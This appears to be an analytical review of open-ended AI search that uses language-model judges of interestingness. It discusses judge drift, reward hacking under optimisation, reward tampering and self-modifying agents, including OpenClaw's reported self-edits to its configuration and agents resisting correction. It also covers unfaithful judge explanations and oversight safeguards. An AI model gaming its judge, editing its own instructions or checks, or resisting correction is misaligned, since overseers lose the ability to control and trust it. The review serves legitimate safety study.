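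A false claim can still be interesting, so this gap doesn't directly measure a failure to be interesting, but it does suggest why novelty is a risky target. Claims are often surprising because they are wrong, and rewarding novelty will favour such claims unless something else checks them. In OMNI-EPIC, the equivalent would be tasks that sound new but that no robot can learn. Training an agent on each task exposes many of these, but the 200-task run was done without training and so lacked this check.

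In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested optimisation against judges trained to predict individual raters' taste in research ideas. Two doctoral researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. For each rater, the team trained a judge to predict the ratings, froze it, and trained a smaller model to generate ideas that the judge would score highly. Each rater then compared new ideas from the generator trained for them with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which.

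| Rater | Rise in the judge's score during training | Rater preferred the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.57 | 46 of 76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.10 | 52 of 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.13 | 43 of 76 |
| First doctoral researcher | Not reported | 19 of 30 |
| Second doctoral researcher | Not reported | 17 of 30 |

All five raters preferred their own generator more often than not, but the human evidence is weak. Random choices would produce a result of at least 19 out of 30 about one time in ten. The judge's score is also a poor guide to the size of the real improvement, since the generator whose score rose most won the smallest share of comparisons. This evidence is only suggestive, because each judge has its own scale and GPT-4.1 was not the generator's starting point.

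Terra also compared the trained generator with the same model before training, and chose the trained version in 60 of 76 cases. It chose the trained version equally often when the untrained model wrote eight ideas and the judge picked the best. The stronger form of optimisation gave the better result here, which counts against any simple rule that optimising harder against a judge makes results worse.

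The safeguards may explain that success. Before the taste judge scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language so that polished wording would not raise its score. A further model subtracted points for weaknesses in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. When Gu and colleagues removed those five penalties and trained mainly on the taste score, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. Removing the taste judge and keeping the penalties had a smaller effect, and Terra preferred the full system in 51 of 76.

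So a generator trained mostly to satisfy a model of Terra's taste did badly by Terra's own taste. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the one Zhang and colleagues had in mind, and it supports their prediction. But the evidence is limited because Terra is a language model and nobody compared the taste-only generator with the untrained one. Training without the penalties may have improved the ideas a little or made them worse.

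Other studies report large gains without any human check. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper had more citations. They then used it to train models that propose follow-up research. In majority votes by three other language models, the larger trained model's ideas were preferred to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and the smaller model's 76.5% of the time.

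When the team trained the larger model against a judge that wasn't trained on citations, it still won 73% of the comparisons. Most of the gain therefore didn't require learning what scientists go on to cite. The generator may have become better at proposing research ideas in general, or it may have learned what language models tend to rate highly. Evaluations by three more language models can't show which happened, because those models may share the first judge's biases. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on model evaluators and that nobody carried out the proposed research.

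A yes-or-no verdict can be enough to train against. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) rewarded a small model with 1 or 0 according to a judge's verdict on its writing, and reports that 92% to 97% of its outputs counted as excellent on three measures. OMNI-EPIC's second judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict, so developers could use it as a training target instead of a filter without adding much to the system.

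### Open-endedness with human feedback

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose to keep correcting the judge. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and a second model learns to predict their ratings. That method suits qualities that people recognise but can't easily define. Their example is a simulated robot's backflip, which people can judge by eye without a formula.

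In one version of the proposal, people evaluate the verdicts of a judge like OMNI's, and developers fine-tune the judge on those evaluations, repeating the process as often as necessary. Fine-tuning could correct errors that optimisation has exposed, teach the judge about skills it handled poorly, or adapt it to a particular field.

In the bridge example, people would rate some forty-segment bridges at 4, and the retrained judge would lower its scores for similar ones. The ball game would then outscore them, and further training would shift the generator back. People would also have to rate rejected tasks, because rating only accepted ones can correct scores that are too high but can't reveal tasks the judge wrongly rejected. OMNI-EPIC discards rejected tasks, so developers would have to start keeping them.

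No published open-ended system appears to run this full loop. TIGER comes closest. It learns a judge from a person's ratings and trains a generator against that judge, but it never gives the judge ratings of the trained generator's output. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) adapts a judge of creative writing to individual annotators, which is another part of the proposal.

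The main drawback is the time people must spend rating. Each doctoral researcher in TIGER rated 2,000 ideas. At one minute per idea, that is more than 33 hours of work, and a judgment that requires reading related literature could take far longer. OMNI-EPIC's longest run produced only a tenth as many items, so people could rate every task themselves in a system of that size. A trained judge saves labour only when the system proposes far more tasks than people could read, and then they can check only a small sample of its judgments. Citations avoid the cost of hiring raters, but they accumulate slowly and measure what scientists use, which is not always what interests them.

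Developers also have to choose whose ratings to train the judge on. TIGER's judges agreed with the first doctoral researcher on about 77% of pairs when trained on that researcher's ratings, and on 75% when trained on the second researcher's. A judge trained on Claude Haiku's ratings agreed with the first researcher on only 54% of pairs and with the second on 46%, which is worse than guessing. Part of this gap may come from differences in the judges' inputs, because those trained on language models' ratings also received a literature review. Even so, replacing human raters with cheaper model raters could produce a judge with quite different preferences.

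Retraining can also fail, because the judge is then optimised for a reward of its own. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge trained to write critiques like those of human reviewers. Its reward at first depended on how many of the human points it covered, so it learned to write an excessive number of critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. A later reward also penalised irrelevant points, but after long training the judge began to repeat identical critiques. The researchers then added an instruction to check for repetition.

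Fixing one error may also just let another take its place. Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked one trick by rule in four further runs, and in three of them another trick spread, the one they had predicted would come next. If judges of interestingness behave the same way, one round of human feedback will not be enough, which is presumably why Zhang and colleagues write "as often as necessary".

This makes revising the criterion routine. Someone has to decide to change a written formula, and anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Each round of fine-tuning on human feedback, however, is supposed to change some verdicts on old tasks, so developers counter optimisation pressure by deliberately changing the judge. Each round also leaves tasks in the archive that earlier versions of the judge accepted, and developers must decide whether to judge them again. Whether such a revision also changes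 the system's objective depends on what "objective" means.

### Who revises the criterion in existing systems

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to search for new ideas. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. So while EURISKO changed its heuristics, a person outside the program still judged them.

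*WebRL*, which trains agents to operate websites, automatically retrains its judge on the agent's recent behaviour. This is meant to keep the judge accurate on the agent's current outputs, so that the agent can't shift to behaviour the judge has never seen. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes this retraining as a way to reduce exploitation, but says that keeping a judge reliable under sustained optimisation is still an open problem. WebRL's judge decides whether an agent has completed a task, which has a clearer answer than whether a task is interesting. Retraining on recent outputs would help a judge of interestingness only if the new labels came from a source that the generator couldn't influence.

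Three other systems are closer to open-ended search. AutoDiscovery looks for surprising scientific findings and uses a language model's beliefs to measure surprise. EvoAbstract searches for a formula for mathematical interestingness. Hyperagents rewrites the code of AI agents, including the part that determines how to improve them.

| System | What stays fixed | What changes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
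| AutoDiscovery, with updated beliefs | The definition of surprise | What the model believes | The program shows the model earlier discoveries |
| EvoAbstract | The test that scores each formula | The formula for interestingness | A language model writes and refines candidates |
| Hyperagents | Tasks, scoring and the underlying models | The agents' code, including how they improve | The agents edit it |

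*AutoDiscovery* (2025) rewards Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing evidence. The observer is a language model, and the program estimates its beliefs by asking it the same question repeatedly. If the model calls a hypothesis true in 3 out of 10 answers before an experiment and in 9 out of 10 afterwards, the hypothesis gets a high reward. A change from 9 to 10 gets little. The program then divides its search between lines of inquiry that have produced high rewards and those it has hardly explored. In a human study, about two thirds of the findings that counted as surprising for the model also surprised people.

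The original system measured surprise without using its earlier discoveries, so it could reward a result that one of them had already made predictable. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave the model relevant earlier discoveries before asking for its beliefs. With that information, 37.5% of the supposed surprises turned out to be spurious. A revised search that filtered these out and favoured more varied hypotheses collected about 31% more surprise across five fields. This gain was measured using the updated surprise itself, so it doesn't show that people would find the results more interesting.

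The reward for a given hypothesis now depends on what the system has already found, much as OMNI-EPIC's verdicts depend on its archive. It also depends on the model's initial beliefs, so a replacement model with different beliefs would reward different hypotheses under the same definition of surprise.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, an evolutionary search called EvoAbstract produced the successful measures of interestingness. The search changes the measures but always tests them on rediscovering known concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields. A measure could overfit to those concepts and be a poor guide to unknown mathematics. However, each measure is a program that a mathematician can read, unlike a judge's weights.

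Gangloff counts this among the few systems that learn what is interesting from their own exploration, independently of what people select. That is true of the search, but the test still depends on people's choices, because mathematicians decided which concepts were worth naming.

*HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the most freedom to change themselves. Its lead author, Jenny Zhang, also led OMNI. Each hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that modifies the program, including the modifying part. The system picks agents from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few successful descendants. Each chosen agent writes a changed version of itself, which the system tests and adds to the archive.

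The agents improved at coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. They also developed tools for improving themselves, such as a persistent memory and a record of past performance. Versions developed on the paper-reviewing and robot tasks were then better at producing agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of that benefit came from improvements to the part that modifies agents.

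Even the agents that designed rewards could not decide what counted as a good reward, because a fixed evaluation scored the results. In the main experiments, people also wrote the rule for selecting which agents to develop further. The paper notes that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change both the selection rule and the evaluation, and it reports preliminary experiments with the selection rule. Letting agents edit the evaluation would be a much larger step, since they could raise their scores by making it easier.

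## Does a shift in the model's judgment change the system's objective?

A larger archive, a reworded prompt or a new model can change the judge's judgments of what is interesting, and therefore where the search goes. The search's objective may still be the same, but this is hard to check in an open-ended system because nobody specified where the search was supposed to go.

### Whose objective?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three levels of objectives in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the designers hope to get from the search, including the usually unstated hope that it harms nobody. Explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are what a learning agent produced by the search comes to pursue for itself.

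Their main example is biological evolution, which they discuss as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, which has no obvious connection with that aim. The humans it produced pursue food and sex. These drives served reproduction in their ancestors' environment but now partly work against it. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. Human wants diverged from reproduction while the explicit incentive stayed the same, so a change at one level need not mean a change at another.

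In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive nearly always directly expresses the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues describe the explicit incentive as a speculative hypothesis about which pressures will eventually produce something good, and they compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. OMNI's incentive is less indirect than evolution's, because the designers ask its judge more or less the question they care about.

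In OMNI, the ideal objective is an agent with a growing range of worthwhile skills. The explicit incentives include the foundation model's judgments of what is interesting, learning progress, and the reward for each task. The agent gets a reward for completing its task, such as making a pickaxe, but not for doing something interesting. A shift in the model's judgment therefore changes the explicit incentives immediately and may slowly change the agent's incentives by changing what it practises, but it doesn't change the ideal objective.

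The levels can merge, though. In SENSEI, the model's annotations become the agent's reward, so a change in the model changes the reward the agent receives for the same behaviour. The same is true of a generator that developers train against a judge. Even then, the agent may come to pursue something that merely tends to accompany approval, as humans came to pursue sugar. The levels would merge more fully if a single model proposed tasks, judged them, and learned from the results, because its new preferences would then become the criterion for its next tasks. Hyperagents does not go this far, because it keeps its evaluation fixed. The ideal objective can also merge with the explicit incentives, without any change to the code, if designers stop holding a view of their own and accept whatever the judge approves.

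### The case for no change

As long as the prompt and weights stay fixed, the judge is a single function of the task and the history. Its judgment of a given task changes because the history changes. In the same way, a person's tax bill can rise because she earned more, even though the tax law is the same.

Novelty search works the same way. In a simple version, a robot in a maze is scored by the distance from where it stops to the nearest earlier stopping point. A robot that stops five metres from the nearest earlier point scores 5. A later robot that stops at the same spot scores 0. Each robot can change what counts as new for later ones, but the scoring rule stays the same.

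Formal work on rational agents supports this way of counting. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) lets an agent's utility function depend on its whole history of actions and observations. One example is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is one minus the probability it assigns to its history. A history it assigns 90% is worth 0.1, and one it assigns 10% is worth 0.9. The formula is fixed, even though what the agent still has to learn depends on what it has already seen.

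They reason similarly about Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is. The agent can choose differently in the same situation from one day to the next, but they count it as following one policy throughout, because they define a policy as a mapping from whole histories to actions. By the same reasoning, a judge that approves the first bridge and rejects the twenty-first has applied the same criterion to different histories.

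### The case for change

To someone watching from outside, the system's objective appears to change. Suppose the judge at first prefers a moving bridge to dodgeball and dodgeball to waiting on tables, and a month later it ranks the three in reverse. The search used to produce bridge tasks and now produces restaurant tasks. The designers didn't choose the second ranking and could not have stated it at launch.

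Novelty search's designers can't foresee the future archive either, but they can say how the formula would score candidates against any given archive. With a foundation model as the judge, the only general way to find out is to run it on that archive. So the claim that the criterion has stayed the same means only that the weights and the prompt have stayed the same, which is true but gives the designers little idea of what the judge will rate as interesting.

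Sheth and colleagues centre their account of safety on the claim that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicitly specified objective. They argue that alignment therefore can't mean matching a system to such an objective, and has to concern how the process itself encodes, amplifies and transforms values. But a criterion can be fixed without being written down. Novelty search uses a formula that is both. OMNI with a frozen judge has a fixed criterion that nobody has written down, and a system that changes models halfway through has a criterion that is neither fixed nor written down. The claim therefore holds for every open-ended system only if "objective" means a statement of the results people want, not a rule for selecting what to try next. That is a reasonable use of the word, and novelty search was designed to do without an objective in this sense.

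Ecoffet and colleagues call an incentive explicit once the algorithm applies it, whereas Sheth and colleagues use the word for an incentive that someone has specified. OMNI's judge is part of the explicit incentives in Ecoffet and colleagues' sense, even though no one can determine its criterion from its weights.

Sheth and colleagues also say that a system's objectives can evolve over its lifetime, so a safety check passed today may not hold later. In their formula, an observer certifies one artifact as aligned because its expected loss is below a threshold, but a later artifact's expected loss exceeds that threshold. Because the same observer scores both artifacts, the formula describes a search whose products get worse by an unchanged standard, which can happen even if the search's own criterion stays the same.

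One of their examples fits the claim better. OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The system had altered the text that was supposed to guide it, which is a change in *p* in the notation for the judge, and the tax-law comparison no longer applies.

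### Same function

Both cases appeal to something staying the same, and they disagree about what it has to be. The no-change case looks for an unchanged function. Suppose developers replace the judge once the archive holds 100 tasks. Anyone can define a larger function K that covers both judges:

K(x; h) = J(x; h, p, θ₁) while the archive holds fewer than 100 tasks

K(x; h) = J(x; h, p, θ₂) from then on

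K itself never changes. But a fixed K can be constructed in the same way for any sequence of judges, even one that reverses all its verdicts every Tuesday, if the history records the date. Having a fixed K is therefore too lenient a test of whether a system's objective has stayed the same.

This is a special case of a general result. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. They prove that once someone has chosen how to score a whole course of events, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a single unchanging reward. The rewritten problem stores the full history in the current state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is the score for everything that happened. The best policies are the same in both versions. As they point out, this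 doesn't help anyone choose the score, which was the hard part. Everitt and colleagues make a related observation that, for agents that can't modify themselves, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest value to doing what that policy would do.

We could solve this by requiring the function to be fixed before the run begins. This rules out K if the second model did not exist at launch. But developers could commit in advance to retraining the judge every month on new human ratings. The retraining rule would then be fixed, and the ratings would be another input, like the archive. Whether the criterion has changed after a month depends on whether we count the judge's weights as part of the rule or as data the rule has processed.

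The mathematics doesn't settle whether a shift in the model's judgment changes the system's objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in agents that interfere with their own reward. Nothing in a standard formal model of an agent and its environment marks this interference as tampering unless someone first specifies which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are legitimate.

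### Same ranking

A growing archive is enough to change how the judge ranks a fixed list of tasks. In the maze, a stopping point that scored 5 can fall below one that scores 3 as soon as another robot stops near the first point. The case for change suggests a stricter and more practical standard, under which the objective has changed if the judge ranks the same tasks differently after the shift. This standard fails because it would give novelty search a new objective at almost every step.

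Keeping both the history and the tasks fixed removes this problem. The test then detects judge drift, but it can't show whether the drift matters or is an improvement.

With the synonyms in Crafter, the shift in judgment was an improvement, because the edited prompt gave GPT-3 a missing fact about the agent. If the edit had instead added a falsehood that produced the same verdicts elsewhere, the test would have given the same result.

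The test can also miss a change, since a stricter judge may rank tasks in the same order as the old one but reject far more of them. And comparing two judges on existing tasks can't show how they would judge tasks that nobody has invented yet.

### Same target

By a third standard, the objective is unchanged if the system still aims at what its designers intended. The edit about synonyms then did not change the objective, because Zhang and colleagues had always wanted tasks that were new to the agent. Retraining on human ratings can also leave the objective unchanged, although it changes the model's verdicts on purpose. This standard comes closest to ordinary usage, and without one like it, it makes no sense to call one update a correction and another a fault.

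However, it needs a human standard to compare the judge with, and people don't agree consistently about what is interesting outside the clear cases. People also change, and the system may cause the change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob scores this at −100 now but would score it at +100 as a believer. A system that maximises the scores Bob gives at each step loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him yields a net gain of 800 over ten steps.

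In a companion example, Diana is tired and on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. After exercising, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. The numbers and the transitions are identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with Bob's earlier self and Diana's later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer, the formal structure may not reveal it.

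The people who rate tasks for a judge could change in the same way. Suppose they find plain ball games dull after rating a thousand tasks with moving bridges. They may have learned to appreciate something, as Diana did, or the system may have spoiled their taste, but their ratings would look the same either way. Sheth and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which human preferences adapt to what machines produce, when the machines should be adapting to people. A judge retrained on such ratings would still match the raters closely as their tastes changed.

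This standard is also too permissive on its own. The designers' intention can stay the same for years while the judge comes to approve almost anything. An unchanged intention shows that the ideal objective is unchanged, but the search follows the explicit incentives, which have to be checked separately.

### Two readings of "interesting"

The third standard depends on what "interesting" refers to in the prompt. If it refers to what people find interesting, each verdict is an estimate, and an update can make the estimates better or worse. If it refers to whatever the current model judges interesting, no update can be wrong, because the new model's verdicts become correct once it replaces the old one.

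Philosophers have a well-developed account of properties that depend on someone's reactions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne, 1995) gives the general form: a thing has such a property if beings of a certain kind would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, an action might be wrong if suitable people who considered it under suitable conditions would disapprove. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) proposes that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and then asks who "we" are. Developers who want human ratings for a judge have to answer the same question when they hire raters.

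Such accounts come in two forms, and the difference matters for model updates. A non-rigid account uses the reactions people have at the time. Vallentyne objects that if some change in the atmosphere made people approve of torture for fun, this account would make torture for fun permissible in that case. A rigid account fixes one set of reactions and applies it to every case. He compares this with the word "water". We may identify water as the clear stuff that flows in our rivers, but we use the word to mean the substance with that chemical structure, so if something else flowed in the rivers later, it wouldn't be water.

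If "interesting" means whatever the current model calls interesting, the definition is non-rigid, so what counts as interesting changes with the model. If an update made the model call a seventh piece of wood interesting for an agent that has already collected six, the seventh piece would be interesting. Developers could avoid this by defining "interesting" by the judgments of one dated model, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024. A later model could then be wrong, but only where it disagreed with the old one, so it would have to repeat the old model's mistakes to be right.

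Vallentyne argues that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, because the fixed reactions only pick out certain features of the things themselves. On that argument, a frozen judge with a fixed prompt amounts to a very complicated formula for whatever features of a task and its history produce a "yes". This is the best philosophical support for the view that the objective doesn't change, but it works only while the judge stays frozen.

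The reference to people can also be rigid or non-rigid. It is rigid if it means people at the time of launch, and non-rigid if it means people at the time of the verdict. If raters later tire of bridges, the objective has changed only under the non-rigid reading. Neither OMNI paper specifies which reading applies.

By "interesting", Zhang and colleagues clearly mean interesting to people, in some sense. They prompt the model about what people would find interesting, and they propose human feedback to correct it. They also predict that optimisation could make the judge a bad guide, which couldn't happen if "interesting" just meant whatever the judge scores highly. The encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* reports a similar objection from the philosopher Mark Johnston. We want to say that something looks red because it is red, but that would explain very little if being red were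 only a disposition to look red. Similarly, designers would like to say that the judge approved a task because it was interesting.

It is easy to confuse the two readings, for example by treating a rise in ANNECS-OMNI, which depends on a model's approval, as progress that people would recognise.

Vallentyne also requires that the reactions respond to the thing itself and are not random or prompted by its surroundings. A judge's verdict that flips by chance, or because the tasks came in a different order, fails this requirement whichever reading we adopt. He also accepts that the relevant people may disagree, which leaves some actions neither permissible nor impermissible. Another moving-bridge task may similarly be neither interesting nor dull. If so, a changed verdict about it would not be an error, but OMNI would still have to treat it as one or the other.

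The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes theories that tie a thing's value to the attitudes it merits rather than those it produces. On these theories, everyone could be wrong about what is interesting. A definition that bores every mathematician today, for example, could merit interest because of what it will make possible. A judge that departed from popular taste might then be better, but the raters could not confirm it.

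### Judging by the old standard or the new one

If an update to the judge can be right or wrong, the answer depends on whether we evaluate it with the old judge or the new one. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when an agent faces this choice about its own utility function. In their example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 for everything.

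An agent that scores the future with whatever function it will have by then replaces its present function with one that always gives full marks. The paper calls this agent hedonistic and proves that the replacement is always an optimal plan for it. An agent that scores the future with its present function, and foresees how the change would affect its play, refuses because its successor would have no reason to win at chess. The paper calls this agent realistic and proves that it makes only harmless modifications. A third agent also uses its present function but fails to foresee that a modification would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and could do damage by accident. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier shown that an agent will not change its function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain by that function.

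OMNI's agents can't choose their judge, so these theorems don't predict their behaviour, but they do describe a mistake developers could make. Suppose the old judge gave the tasks it selected an average of 6 out of 10. The new judge gives the tasks it selects an average of 9, but the old judge would give them 4. Like the hedonistic agent, developers who rely on whichever judge is installed would see the average rise from 6 to 9, while developers who kept using the old judge would see it fall from 6 to 4.

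The old model is not a neutral judge of updates either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistaken initial utility function, and will prefer to stop learning if the function is meant to improve through learning. Developers who evaluated every update with GPT-3's original verdicts would have rejected the correction about synonyms.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a solution and illustrates it with a small grid world. The designers want an agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises the reward it receives changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.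 An agent that plans with its current function and foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans with its current function but ignores the possibility of change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds.

A fourth agent treats the user's correction as evidence about an intended reward that existed from the start. It goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. This formalizes the human reading of "interesting", in which the target stays fixed and the estimate of it improves. But the designers must specify in advance how the user's feedback relates to the target, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss valid corrections. For a judge of interestingness, they would need to know how much a rating reflects interest rather than fatigue or a habit of saying yes.

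### Applying the standards

These arguments favour answering the question separately at each level. The explicit incentives have changed if the system would now treat the same task differently given the same history, for reasons other than chance. Whether the system still pursues the ideal objective depends on what the designers meant by "interesting", and the table assumes they meant what people find interesting. The table's second column counts the prompt and the weights as part of the function, so that nobody can define a larger function that includes an update and then claim that nothing changed.

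| What changes | Same function? | Same ranking of fixed tasks? | Same intended target? | Has the objective changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archive grows | Yes | Often not | Yes | No. The same judge is answering about a more experienced agent. |
| The program retrieves old tasks by a new method | Yes for the judge, no for the whole system | Often not | Usually | The explicit incentives have, if the new comparisons change which tasks pass. |
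| The model happens to answer differently | Yes, with chance as an input | Not always | Yes | No, unless the system stores the answer and reuses it. |
| People reword the prompt | No | Sometimes not | Depends on their reason | The explicit incentives have, if verdicts change. Adding a missing fact serves the old target, but adding a new ground for approval may set a new one. |
| The system rewrites its own prompt | No | Sometimes not | Unknown until someone checks | The explicit incentives have, if verdicts change, and no person chose the change. |
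| A new model replaces the old one, openly or silently | No | Usually not | Unknown until someone compares it with people | The explicit incentives have, if verdicts change. A silent update gives nobody a reason to check the target. |
| Developers retrain the judge on human ratings | No | Not on the corrected tasks | Yes, if the right people rate | The explicit incentives have, on purpose, to serve the same ideal objective. |

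Chance gets a qualified answer because OMNI reuses stored verdicts, so an accidental reply can become a fixed part of the explicit incentives.

A changed verdict doesn't always change the incentives. If a judge switched from calling every Crafter task interesting to calling every one boring, nothing would change in Crafter, but the same switch in OMNI-EPIC would stop the search.

### Tasks nobody had in mind

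The most serious objection to this view is that no evidence could ever show that the designers' objective had changed. Zhang and colleagues turned to a model because they couldn't define what they wanted. If someone had asked them at the start whether a bridge with forty moving segments was interesting, they might have had no answer. In that case, their target was little more than the word "interesting", which doesn't determine which tasks are selected until a judge applies it. A new judge would then give the system a new target rather than a new estimate of the old one, and the developers could call any drift a correction.

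The objection does not hold for clear cases. People can see without a definition that a seventh piece of wood adds little to six, and Zhang and colleagues recognised the mistake about synonyms without one. Such cases limit what the target can be, and a model that misjudges them is wrong by a standard that existed before the model did.

For tasks on which people have no settled view, the objection succeeds. The judge's verdict on such a task doesn't estimate anything that was already fixed, so replacing the judge changes the objective at every level that has one. The share of these tasks will probably grow as a search moves away from familiar activities, as its designers intend. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it may be desirable for the products of a search to go beyond the search's incentives, as humans did when they came to care about justice and love as well as reproduction. A judge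 tied to present human taste might reject such products, while a judge free of that taste might approve them or approve worthless ones. The people who installed the second judge would have no earlier opinion to test its verdicts against.

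## How can people oversee a criterion that is not written down?

An overseer can sometimes prove that a search guided by a formula, such as the one in novelty search, will never favour a certain kind of behaviour. If a model is the judge, the overseer has to rely on tests, which support only statistical conclusions. For example, if the judge rejects all 300 tasks in a random sample of pointless ones, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such tasks. This conclusion holds only for tasks like those in the sample.

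A model also helps the overseer, who can discuss with it in plain language what Zhang and colleagues could not define. In OMNI-EPIC, GPT-4o writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The prompt is also in English, so people who can't program can propose changes. Adding one fact about the agent corrected GPT-3's mistake about synonyms, whereas correcting a formula would have required someone who understood how it measured similarity. But the effect of an edit is as hard to predict as the verdicts are. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted a warning against trivial contributions, agreement with reviewers fell for one model and rose for another.

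### Can the stated reasons be trusted?

Written reasons help an overseer only if they reflect what produced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested models by having them choose between pairs of answers with labels unrelated to quality. The models favoured answers labelled as new (2025) over old (1950), and answers attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model. Their written justifications never mentioned the labels.

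The researchers used two measures, which also appear in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026). The verdict shift rate is the share of choices that change when the two labels swap places. The cue acknowledgment rate is how often the written reasoning mentions the label. When the shift rate is high and the acknowledgment rate is low, the labels affect the verdicts in a way that nobody could discover by reading the explanations.

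A model's reasons can persuade people even when they cite features that did not cause the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this rationalization bias and proposes testing for it by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the verdict and the explanation stay the same.

An overseer could also test a judge's explanation by changing something it cites. Suppose GPT-4o calls a task boring and gives as its reason that the robot has already crossed a bridge with gaps. The overseer can remove that bridge from the prompt and ask again. If the answer is still "boring", the verdict didn't depend on the stated reason. None of these studies tested judgments of interestingness, but their results are a good reason to treat a judge's explanations as guesses to check, not as a record of how it reached the verdict.

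### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the model version and prompt | Silent updates and careless edits | Mistakes the judge already makes, and chance |
| Logging each verdict with the full prompt | Lets people trace a changed verdict to the archive, the wording or the model | Whether the verdict was right |
| Re-judging old tasks after an update | Judge drift | Changes that affect only new kinds of task |
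| Having people review accepted and rejected tasks | Mistakes in both directions, including those that the old and new judges share | Rare mistakes, and tasks that reviewers can't assess |
| Measuring progress without the judge | A search that satisfies the judge and nobody else | Whatever the other measure leaves out |
| Requiring approval for changes | Changes that no person chose | Bad changes that look good to the approver |

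Fixing the model version is easy, but it doesn't make the verdicts consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts from a single dated model varied between runs, in two model families. A fixed judge can also become less accurate when the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) describes judges that agree with people at launch but stop agreeing once users behave differently. The paper also calls this judge drift, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed. Changes in the cases are a nuisance for a chatbot, but an open-ended search is supposed to produce them.

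A useful log contains the task, the old tasks that the program retrieved, the prompt, the model version and the complete reply. It should also contain the tasks that the judge rejected. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of systems that take part in improving themselves, propose a measure that depends on such records:

selection shift = average risk after selection − average risk of all proposals

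In their example, one of two equally weighted proposals leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%, so the average is 20%. A process that always selects the second raises the rate to 30%. An overseer could make the same comparison with people's ratings of interest instead of risk, to find out whether the judge improves on the raw proposals.

Human review also has to include rejected items. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a commercial system in which a model checks written explanations of recommendations. Each week, people relabel about 300 explanations, drawn in fixed proportions from those the judge passed, marked for revision or dropped. The sample favours newer products, where the developers expect drift first. A purely random sample would work badly for a judge that rejects very little. At the rejection rate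 of OMNI-EPIC's best-described run, 1 in 23, a sample of 300 tasks would include only about 13 rejected ones.

In that system, at least three people rate the same items, and the developers set the judge's pass mark by how much those people disagree. This would suit interestingness well, because the judge isn't required to agree with people more than they agree with one another.

Ecoffet and colleagues warn that human input could make an open-ended search too resource-intensive to run, and call for research into which kinds of input have the most effect. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass worrying cases to more capable supervisors. This saves work, but if the lightweight monitor is a language model, its criterion for flagging cases is also unwritten.

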